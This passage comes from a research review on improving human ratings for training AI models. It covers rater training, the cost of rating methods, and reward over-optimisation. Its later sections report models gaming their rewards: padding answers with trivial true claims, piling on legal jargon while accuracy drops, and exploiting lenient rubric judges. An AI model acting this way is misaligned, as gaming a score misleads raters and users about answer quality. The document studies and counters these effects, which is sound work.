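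The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two groups this size would detect a true effect of d = 0.50 only about four times in ten. Still, experienced raters may be harder to train than students. *Workplace-based assessment* (2012), a study of how doctors judge trainees, describes the results of rater training as often disappointing. It suggests that courses tend to teach raters how to use a form without addressing their existing ideas about good work. As a remedy, it proposes frame-of-reference training, which the surgeons received.

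*Beyond rating accuracy*, an analysis of data from four studies, found that frame-of-reference training was most effective at helping raters identify poor performance. That could help raters who approve too many wrong AI answers. But raters can see everything that matters in a videotaped performance, whereas some errors in AI answers are visible only to someone who knows or looks up the facts. Teaching raters a standard does not supply those facts, so the training could well have a smaller effect on AI ratings.

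### Changing how people state a preference

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested rater training on people whose choices trained a reward model. Participants compared two short paths in a simple computer game, rather than AI answers, and chose the better one. In the game, a delivery vehicle earned 50 points for reaching its goal and one for each coin, and lost one for every move.

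Either of two paths could be called "better" if one has earned more points so far but the other shows better decisions because it heads for the goal. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume one of these standards, and it may learn the wrong thing if people use the other. The researchers tried to move participants towards each standard in turn.

| Change | People per group | Shift towards points so far | Shift towards good decisions |
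|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's score on the standard | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Training, then rating the same game | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then rating a different game | 10 | yes | no |
| Rewording the question | 9 | yes, but small | not significant |

In the training, people learned to calculate the relevant score, studied a worked example and practised with feedback. They then judged 50 pairs of paths. The trained groups also saw a differently worded question, so the training may not account for the whole effect. Each group had ten people, but the statistical tests compared individual choices, and each person made dozens, so the results look more certain than they are.

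The training did not always carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the quality of decisions and then learning new rules tired people out. Participants who did these calculations reported more trouble concentrating than those who only added up points. Untrained people also already judged mostly by the quality of decisions, which left less room for improvement.

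The easiest change was to reword the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the question about decision-making again had no significant effect. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but its only significant effect was to shift them towards judging the quality of decisions.

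The question "Which answer do you prefer?" is just as ambiguous for AI answers, since a rater may prefer the one that is correct or the one that is pleasant to read. A clearer question and some training could get more raters to judge correctness. But the participants in this study knew the rules of the game and could work out the right choice, whereas a rater who intends to judge the correctness of an AI answer may still be unable to find the error.

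### Practice pairs for AI raters

Several projects described earlier, such as LFQA-E and GopherCite, test their raters before relying on their judgments. Such a test can pass raters who judge only by polish if the more polished answer is usually the correct one. If that is true in 90% of the test pairs, a rater who always chooses the more polished answer scores 90% without checking anything.

Practice pairs should separate presentation from content. For example, a shop reduces an £80 coat by 25%, then takes a further 20% off the reduced price, and the question is what percentage a shopper saves in total. In one pair, a confident, well-organised answer adds the percentages and gives 45%, while a clumsy one correctly gives 40%. In a second pair, on a similar problem, the polished answer is right and the clumsy one is wrong. After each choice, the rater immediately sees which answer is correct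 and why. For the coat, the explanation is that the second discount applies to £60, not £80, so the final price is £48, which is 40% less than £80.

Training needs both kinds of pair because, if the polished answer were always wrong, raters could get full marks by always choosing the clumsy one. They would have replaced one habit with another, like the students who spread out their scores to avoid halo. The table shows what could happen, using invented figures for the share of pairs that raters judge correctly.

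| Raters | Polished answer right | Polished answer wrong | Equal mix | Real work, polished answer right in 70% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 70% | 78% |
| Trained to distrust polish | 60% | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| Trained to check content | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 83.5% |

If a developer tested raters only on pairs where the polished answer is wrong, both kinds of training would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, but the raters who learned to distrust polish would do worse in their real work than before training. If the polished answer is wrong in half the test pairs, always choosing it and always choosing the clumsy one both score 50%, so only raters who judge the content can do better.

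An unbalanced set does not always create such a habit. The intelligence analysts mentioned in the first section trained mostly on AI-generated images, yet their criterion hardly moved. But balancing the pairs is an easy precaution, and it lets the developer measure whether a habit has formed.

The set should also include pairs in which both answers are polished or both are clumsy, so that raters can't treat a difference in style as a clue. The errors should vary, and include invented statistics, selective quotations and missing warnings. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), which summarises training methods in medical education, lists comparing adjacent levels of quality as a typical exercise. For AI answers, that would mean comparing a correct answer with one that contains a single plausible mistake, since raters need little practice at rejecting absurd answers. If raters can find a mistake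 only by checking an outside source, the practice task should let them search for that source, and the feedback should show them the passage that reveals the mistake.

Raters who improve during practice may only have memorised the errors or learned how the trainer writes a wrong answer, so developers need to test them on new pairs with different subjects and different kinds of polish. A second test some weeks later would show whether the improvement lasts.

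## What the methods cost in rater time

Courses and retests take hours that raters could have spent rating answers. Most of the other methods also take rater time, so a developer on a fixed budget needs to know how many usable ratings each method produces per hour (its throughput) and how accurate those ratings are.

The table collects the costs from the experiments described so far. Where there is no comparable timing, the cell is empty.

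| Method | Measured rater time | Fixed cost | Evidence that it helps human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting answers into one style | | Instructions for the rewriter and a check of its output | Weak: no comparison with unedited AI answers |
| Correcting votes for style | None, since it happens after the vote | A statistical model | Weak: no gold labels |
| Masking | | Rules that find the markers | Very weak: no test of a masking interface |
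| Splitting into claims | 18 seconds more per comparison | Splitting software | Moderate: 160 people, but only ten pairs |
| Reference answers | | A trusted answer to every question | Indirect: only AI judges worked both with and without one |
| Checking evidence | 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 1.0 with an AI explanation | A search tool or an AI assistant | Moderate: several experiments with gold labels, but the benefit faded with practice |
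| Separate scores | | Definitions and guidelines | Mixed: less overlap between scores, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Scoring one answer at a time | | A definition for each point on the scale | Weak: mostly from AI judges |
| Warnings | Hardly any | A few sentences, or an error detector | Mixed: small gains in some experiments |
| Rater training | | About 90 minutes per rater, plus practice items | Good for ratings of employees, little for AI answers |

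Time spent preparing a reference answer adds less to each rating when the reference is used for more ratings. Suppose a specialist needs 20 minutes to write one, and five raters each use it to judge ten answers. The writing time then adds 24 seconds to each of the 50 ratings, compared with 20 minutes if the reference were used for only one. Raters also need time to read it.

An AI assistant takes far more rater time to set up. To build theirs, Jain and colleagues asked trained raters to write out examples of the whole fact-checking process and compare pairs of outputs, and they prepared a detailed tutorial for this work. They also needed gold labels to test the assistant, which took another 5,754 verdicts, with three fact-checkers judging each sentence.

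### Weighing accuracy against speed

When raters choose between two options, a simple formula puts accuracy and speed on one scale. If raters are right 61.6% of the time, 1,000 votes include about 616 right and 384 wrong, so the right votes lead by about 232. The average lead per vote is 2p − 1, where p is the raters' accuracy. Chance variation in the lead grows only with the square root of the number of votes, so the number of votes needed for a reliable result is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)². The information in each vote is therefore roughly proportional to (2p − 1)².

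Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) proved in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the number of votes needed per item grows in proportion to (1/q) log(1/ε). Here ε is the error rate the developer will accept, and q is the average of (2p − 1)² across raters, where p is the probability that a rater answers correctly. Doubling q halves the number of votes needed.

DxHF raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3%. The formula gives 0.054 for the lower accuracy and 0.106 for the higher, so a vote with DxHF gives almost twice as much information. DxHF therefore yields more information per hour if a comparison takes less than about twice as long. It added an average of 18 seconds, so this condition is met when an ordinary comparison takes more than a little over 18 seconds. Most people would need longer than that just to read two answers of at least five sentences each. If an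 ordinary comparison takes a minute, for example, DxHF yields about 50% more information per hour (46 comparisons at 0.106 each, against 60 at 0.054).

This estimate is sensitive to small differences in accuracy because squaring magnifies them. If the true gain were one point instead of 4.7, which the data do not rule out, an ordinary comparison would have to last at least 100 seconds for DxHF to save rater time. However, each participant used DxHF for only five comparisons, and Shi and colleagues suggest that some of the extra time went into learning the tool.

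Random errors in the gold labels would not change the ratio between the two values of 2p − 1. *RLTHF* (2025) reports many wrong labels in HH-RLHF, the source of DxHF's gold labels, and its researchers reversed 25% of the labels before using the data. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, the raters' true accuracy would be 73.2% and 82.6%, and both values of 2p − 1 would double. But if the earlier raters and the new ones wrongly preferred the same polished answers, the measured accuracies could mislead in either direction.

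The formula also applies to one-time training. Suppose a 90-minute course permanently raises a rater's accuracy from 75% to 78%. The information per vote rises from 0.25 to 0.31, so the trained rater catches up with an untrained one in total information after a little over seven hours, including the course. A developer who hires raters for one afternoon would get more information by skipping the course.

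### When more votes do not help

Karger and colleagues assume that raters make errors independently, that all items are equally hard, and that raters are right more often than not. A polished wrong answer can break all three assumptions. The table shows how often a majority vote is right if each rater has only a 40% chance of judging such an answer correctly, and if a better method raises that chance to 60%.

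| Number of raters | Majority right, 40% each | Majority right, 60% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

With the original method, a developer who pays for five votes gets a worse verdict than one who pays for a single vote. The formula doesn't show this, because (2p − 1)² is 0.04 in both columns. Karger and colleagues point out that a crowd that is always wrong would get a perfect score of 1.

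*Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) models answers more realistically by giving each item its own probability of looking positive to a rater who makes no slips. In such a model, more votes give a more precise estimate of how an answer looks to people, even if that impression is wrong. This is the main argument for improving the rating method before collecting more votes.

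The raters at Google DeepMind seem to have made some of the same mistakes. In the first round, taking the majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent and the sentences equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

Random errors do less damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that, up to a point, reward models performed about as well after researchers randomly reversed some of the training labels.

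Higher pay does not reliably solve the problem either. When Jain and colleagues offered unassisted raters a bonus for accuracy on the hard sentences, accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Karger and colleagues cite research in which higher pay made crowdworkers faster but no more accurate.

### Ratings per hour at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues also report that raters produced 25.2 ratings per hour in the first round, when they had no assistance, and 14.2, 14.8 and 13.0 in later rounds. These figures are not enough to conclude that assistance nearly doubled the time per rating.

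The first round covered all 1,918 sentences. The next two covered only the 611 on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, and these were probably harder to check. The figures of 14.2 and 13.0 also combine several displays and include raters who had no assistance. To measure how assistance affects rating time, researchers would have to compare assisted and unassisted raters on the same sentences in the same round.

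### Timing error marking in translation

Translation researchers have timed quick and thorough methods more directly. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error, judge its severity and assign it to a category. Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the categories and adds an overall score from 0 to 100.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, compared ESA with MQM on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human source. The average of the annotators' median times per paragraph was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM, or 32% less time with ESA. When all annotators' times were pooled, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds, or 23% less. With both methods, 94.9% of system pairs were in the same order as in a separate, more thorough MQM evaluation. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour, so an MQM annotation cost nearly three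 times as much, based on the averaged medians.

The comparison is not quite fair, because different people used each method. When researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, annotators marked the replaced parts only 56% of the time with ESA, compared with 76% with MQM. The ESA scores still reflected the damage, as the undamaged version scored higher in 86% of cases.

Both methods may have been too quick. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had people spend much longer on English-to-Russian translations. In-house annotators with good English used ESA, and professional translators used a new method, RATE, which has ten main error types, five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The table compares both groups with the annotators of WMT, a yearly translation competition.

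| Annotators and method | Median minutes per translation | Errors marked per translation | Errors per minute | Groups of systems told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators, ESA | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 2 |
| In-house annotators, ESA | 2.46 | 3.34 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.31 | 4.66 | 0.7 | 7 |

The last column shows how many statistically distinct groups the eight translation sources formed when ranked by overall score. The errors-per-minute figures are rough because each divides an average by a median, but they suggest that the in-house annotators found errors fastest. The professionals found more errors but took longer per error. There is no gold label for translation errors, so some of the errors they marked may be mistaken.

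Popov and colleagues also collected three ESA annotations per translation instead of one. The scores became more stable but still separated only six groups. Three ESA annotations take about 7.4 minutes, which is longer than one RATE annotation. This gives only weak support for improving the method rather than adding annotations. The RATE annotators were more skilled, which may explain the better results, and they earned twice as much per hour, so one RATE annotation costs more than three ESA annotations.

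### Letting an AI model go first

Developers can try to save time by having raters correct an AI model's work. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark likely errors, which annotators then edited before giving a score. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the final annotations contained more than three times as many marks. The time per segment, which is more useful for budgeting, fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

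Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, found similarly small savings with professional translators at Google. Starting from an AI model's error marks saved 12% of the time for Chinese-to-English and 2% for English-to-German. It also brought the annotations closer to a more careful evaluation in which people reviewed human marks. But when the researchers planted false error marks, annotators left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese-to-English and 25% for English-to-German, and one annotator left 79% unchanged.

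Skipping items saves more. Zouhar and colleagues calculate that leaving out segments in which GPT-4 found no errors would have cut the budget by almost 25% and swapped only one pair of systems in the ranking. They also warn of bias towards systems built on the same model, since GPT-4's translations ranked first both in GPT-4's evaluation and in the one annotators did with AI assistance. Newer AI models are still poor at locating errors. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best ones in a 2025 competition scored 9% to 13% on a measure of how accurately they marked the characters containing errors, compared with 47% for people.

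### Saving the slow method for some answers

Developers can use a quick method on most answers and a slow one where it is likely to change the verdict. At Google DeepMind, routing sent only 280 of the 1,918 sentences to human raters. With 5.5 ratings per sentence, rating the full set would take about 420 hours at the first round's speed, while the 280 hard sentences would take about 110 hours, even at the slower speed of 14.2 ratings per hour. The combined verdicts were also more accurate than the majority verdicts of human raters on the full set.

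Routing saves rater time, but it means people never see the AI's confident mistakes. It also gives people the items they are most likely to get wrong. *RLTHF*, which uses a similar approach to train reward models, warns that wrong human labels on such items tend to carry over into later rounds. Since people get the hardest items, it makes little sense to have them use the quickest method.

A developer can also choose which answers get an evidence check by how much harm a mistake could do. An answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin deserves a check even if every rater feels sure of it, while an answer about film trivia probably does not.

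Neither rule catches errors in answers that look both safe and unimportant, so some of the slow checks should go to a random sample. Suppose raters quickly approve 5,000 answers, and other raters then check the evidence for 200 of them, chosen at random, which takes about 13 hours at four minutes per answer. If they find 20 wrong answers, the share of wrong answers among all 5,000 is probably between 6% and 15%. These checks don't correct errors in the other 4,800 answers, but they let the developer compare the error rates of polished and plain answers in the sample. If the polished answers are wrong more often, more quick votes are unlikely to help, and the developer has a reason to use the slow method on more polished answers.

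## What happens when a model is trained against these ratings

In most experiments so far, raters judged answers that models had written before anyone tried the new method. A developer who adopts the method will also train a model on the resulting ratings, and that model will learn to write answers that score well under it. Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training, when done with ordinary ratings, raised the share of wrong answers that people approved (the false positive rate). A better rating method may start with a lower rate and then lose that advantage as the model trains.

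### Over-optimisation

A model's training score can keep rising while its answers get worse by a more trustworthy standard, which researchers call over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a large reward model in place of human raters, because they couldn't afford enough human judgments. They used the large model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model's score (the training score) and checked them with the large model's score (the gold score).

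The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest training score. The gold score then followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. At first the gold score rises with d, but the loss grows with d² and eventually outweighs the gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.90 for the best of 16 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

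Random errors in the training score can explain why the gold score rises more slowly, but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from unusual answers, for which the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

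Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the difference between raters' labels and what people want. It treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, so a polished wrong answer that scored well counted as good. Their curves show only the loss from predicting raters imperfectly, and any bias in the raters' own judgments adds to that loss.

A flawed score does harm when its errors favour some answers over others. A score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal model against an imperfect reward. Its answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by 86 words on average, while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points.

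### Collecting more ratings

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much a developer can gain by collecting more comparisons. In their model, the largest possible improvement in the gold score grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. A developer with few comparisons should therefore also stop training early, because a K much larger than log M adds the risk of over-optimisation without adding to the possible gain.

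The researchers tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. They selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, rather than training the model that wrote them. The predicted curve fitted the results well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model). A curve based on log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while a straight line fitted much worse (0.571). The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly.

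If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 increases it by only about 4%. By the previous section's estimate, a vote collected with DxHF is worth almost two ordinary votes. If DxHF only reduced random errors, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would therefore see little improvement in the trained model. A rating method can make a larger difference by removing a bias that raters share.

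Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training, so that the reward model learns from the model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds raises the final gold score in proportion to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Fresh ratings correct the reward model's mistakes about new answers, but if raters approve a new kind of polished error, every round will reward it again.

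### What training does when one feature is hidden

A simple model shows why removing one source of bias may not be enough. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Suppose human ratings also add up quality and two features that raters like but that do not improve an answer, namely tidy layout and selective evidence. Each counts equally:

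rating = quality + layout + selective evidence

Suppose also that training divides a fixed amount of effort among the three components, and that the squares of the three amounts must sum to 1. Each further improvement in one component then takes more away from the others. The rating is highest when each amount is proportional to its component's weight. Since the weights are equal, each amount is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

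| Rating method | Quality | Layout | Selective evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Layout hidden | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Both features hidden | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing hidden, but quality counts double | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Hiding the layout raises quality from 0.58 to 0.71, but selective evidence rises just as much, because the effort that went into layout now goes into both. Users may end up worse off if selective evidence does serious harm. Suppose layout is harmless, but each unit of selective evidence cancels 1.5 units of quality. An answer's value to the user is then 0.58 − 1.5 × 0.58 = −0.29 under the ordinary rating, and −0.35 with the layout hidden. If nothing is hidden and the rating gives quality double weight, the value is 0.20.

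In this model, helping raters recognise quality helps more than hiding a harmless feature. That favours reference answers and evidence checks over rewriting and masking, provided those checks and answers lead raters to give quality more weight. Real training is more complicated because some features take much more effort to produce than others, and a hidden feature may be the most harmful one.

Each method leaves something that a trained model could exploit:

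| Rating method | What could still win approval |
|---|---|
| Rewriting into one style | Selective evidence, impressive names for ordinary ideas |
| Correcting votes for style | Fluency and other features that nobody measures |
| Masking confidence | Length, layout and smooth argument |
| Splitting into claims | Many easy claims, or true claims that mislead together |
| Reference answers | Mentioning as many likely key points as possible |
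| Citation checks | Cherry-picked quotations and weak sources |
| Separate scores | Polish that raises the correctness score itself |
| Warnings and training | Techniques that the warning or course did not cover |

Most of these risks are predictions, but earlier results make some of them plausible. For example, distractors flipped AI judges' choices, and false claims became more believable when the model writing them had access to the strategies in the prebunking. Researchers have tested the risk most directly for claims, written criteria and style, though mostly with AI judges.

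### Easy claims

When a score is the share of an answer's claims that a source supports, a model can raise it by adding claims that are certain to be true. A biography with ten claims, five of them false, scores 50%. If the model adds 15 obvious statements, such as that the subject is a person and has a career, the score rises to 80% even though all five false claims are still there.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested this weakness in FActScore. They trained a small Mistral model to write biographies that either listed trivial facts or repeated the same safe facts in different words. They also propose a filter, Core, that selects which claims to score. It never selects two claims if one implies the other, and it gives little or no weight to claims that would be true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists".

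| Biographies | Ordinary FActScore | With the Core filter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

The ordinary score ranked both kinds of empty biography far above the normal ones, and the filter reversed the order. But the filter may also penalise normal answers. On medical questions scored with a similar system, it lowered their score from 83.4% to 71.3%.

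Jiang and colleagues gave the model examples of empty text to imitate rather than rewarding it for a high FActScore, so their experiment shows that the score has a weakness but not that a model trained on the score would learn to exploit it. A human rater would probably notice one claim repeated ten times in a biography. A rater who sees one claim at a time, or a random half of the claims, might not. This is another reason to have raters read the whole answer.

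### Rewards for factual precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did train a model against a claim-based score. Working at Meta, they used Llama 3.1 8B and a faster version of VeriScore, a system that splits an answer into claims and checks each one by web search. Their full reward had three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number, so the first part measures precision. The second part rewards detail. In the third part, B is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer over a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The numbers λ and μ set the weights.

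The researchers tried different combinations on six sets of factual questions. GPT-4o decided how often each trained model's answer beat the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
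| Precision and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone greatly reduced the share of unsupported claims but made the answers less helpful overall. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail, but the win rate fell further. The researchers found that the model was adding true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he practised immigration law and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

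Rewarding precision can also make answers less detailed, though this didn't happen in the reinforcement learning runs. In a simpler form of training, the researchers had the model write ten answers to each question and imitate the one with the highest precision. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The "+ 1" in the reward formula may explain the difference. An answer whose only claim is true gets 0.50 for precision, while one with 30 claims, all true, gets 0.97, so the formula gives some credit for detail.

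Comparing each answer with a reference answer largely solved the relevance problem, though precision was 1.6 points lower than with training on precision alone. The comparison also brought back a general preference, which style can influence. A small AI judge supplied this preference during training and GPT-4o supplied it in testing, and Chen and colleagues did not validate the results with people. The AI judges found the final answers better supported and more helpful, but the study did not test whether people would approve fewer of the remaining errors.

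### Training on rubrics

Many developers now train models using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. Like methods in earlier sections, rubrics break a judgment into smaller questions and can include key points from a reference answer.

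Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three checkers rejected.

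| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the checkers before training | Wrong new credits, early → late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Weak judge, science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agreed with stronger models on more than four in five criteria ended up giving new credits that were wrong about two thirds of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because agreement covers all criteria and the last column covers only new credits. But a developer who tested that judge only on the untrained model's answers would have had little warning of these errors.

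The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, only implied the required point, or covered a related topic instead. For example, a criterion might require an answer about warfarin to mention the bleeding risk and tell the user to consult a pharmacist, and a judge might give full credit to an answer that mentioned only the risk. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, so the model mostly came to exploit the same kinds of error more often. Human raters can make these mistakes too, although the study did not test how often they do.

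Some problems remained even after training with the strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less correct, concise and relevant. Checking answers against a reference's key points carries the same risk. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes an attempt to repair faults in the rubrics before training starts.

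### Changing the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each one at every training step. GPT-4o-mini gave the training score, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the gold score on separate test questions. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with full rubrics, its gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240. The gold score then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same test answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

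| Share of criteria left out | Medical gold score, steps 400–600 | Science gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria hardly changed the best score reached during training, but it slowed the decline afterwards. The science score still fell by more than 16 points. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from the method, but finding the peak requires a trustworthy score to check against.

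Leaving out criteria at random does not change their average weight, so it would make no difference in the effort model above. Yang and colleagues' intuition is that the random changes discourage a model from relying on any single criterion. Removing similar criteria together also helps. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. If they are removed as a group, the requirement disappears half the time.

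Developers could try something similar with human raters by changing the rating method between batches. If confident wording raised a model's ratings in one batch, it would raise them less in a batch where the interface masked that wording. But alternating methods would not reveal a missing warning that raters overlook under all of them.

### Reward models and style

Even if a better interface leaves raters with only a slight preference for style, a reward model can exaggerate it. When raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns no other feature that predicts their choice, its best prediction is always the longer answer. Training a model against it then consistently rewards writing more.

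Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. People's votes were somewhat correlated with length and formatting, and both correlations were stronger in the models' predictions. Early in training, the models were right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one.

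More data and larger models reduced this reliance on style, but it stayed above the level in the human votes. As training continued, accuracy rose on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. The reward models first learned to favor longer answers, then slowly learned when people preferred shorter ones. A reward model trained on a few thousand carefully collected ratings may never reach that second stage unless it has already trained on a larger dataset.

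WorldPM also gives some indirect support for careful rating procedures. The researchers tested their reward models against several sets of judgments, with and without a correction for style. The correction made a large difference for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments, but little for HelpSteer2, whose annotators had guidelines and checks on their agreement. HelpSteer2's questions and answers also differ from those in the other sets, so its rating procedure may not be the only reason.

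Another approach is to edit the reward model after training, as *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does for features such as length, formatting, confidence, flattery and emoji. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, then multiplies them by weights to get a score. BiasReducer finds the pattern in those numbers that goes with a feature, partly by comparing rewrites that add or remove the feature. It then changes the weights so that the pattern affects the score less. For each new set of answers, it chooses which features to correct without knowing which answers people prefer.

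Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8% on pairs of Arena answers in which style conflicted with people's preference. That is a large improvement, but random guessing would score 50%. The edited models' individual scores ranged from 39.7% to 69.6%.

The researchers also trained two small answering models against one of the reward models, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

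| Answering model and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary wordiness | Sycophancy | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

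When trained with the edited reward, both models wrote shorter, less sycophantic answers of similar or better quality, so the benefit remained after training, at least for these features. The test did not measure whether people approved fewer wrong answers, and an AI judge could give higher quality scores for features that BiasReducer does not correct, such as selective evidence.

### Selecting a model for a ranking

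Developers can optimise for ratings without any training, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that people rate highest. If ten versions are equally good and the random error in each one's rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated version will on average appear about 15 points better than it is.

New votes would remove the part of the winner's advantage that came from luck, but not the part that came from style. If one of the ten versions is more cheerful and voters like cheerfulness, it will keep winning. Correcting the votes for tone would help, but a developer who selects by the corrected ranking will tend to pick a version that pleases voters in some way the correction does not measure. To find out whether the winner is also more accurate, the developer needs to test the versions on questions with gold labels that were not used in the selection.

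### An experiment with two rating methods

None of the training experiments above compares two ways of collecting ratings from people. GopherCite comes closer because its developers trained it on judgments from raters who saw quotations alongside the answers. But its results on TruthfulQA cannot show whether training on ratings collected without quotations would have led to more or fewer answers that were supported but false.

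A direct test would start with one model and one set of questions with gold labels. One group of raters would judge the model's answers in an ordinary interface, and another would judge the same answers with the new method, such as an evidence check. Both groups would work for the same number of hours, so the slower method would produce fewer ratings. The researchers would then train one copy of the model on each set of ratings, using the same algorithm and amount of training. A third copy, trained on the gold labels, would show how much improvement was possible.

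New raters would judge answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. Some would use the ordinary interface and others the new method, and both groups would see answers from every model. This would distinguish the effect of a model making fewer convincing errors from the effect of an interface making errors easier to see. The table shows two possible results for the new method, with invented figures.

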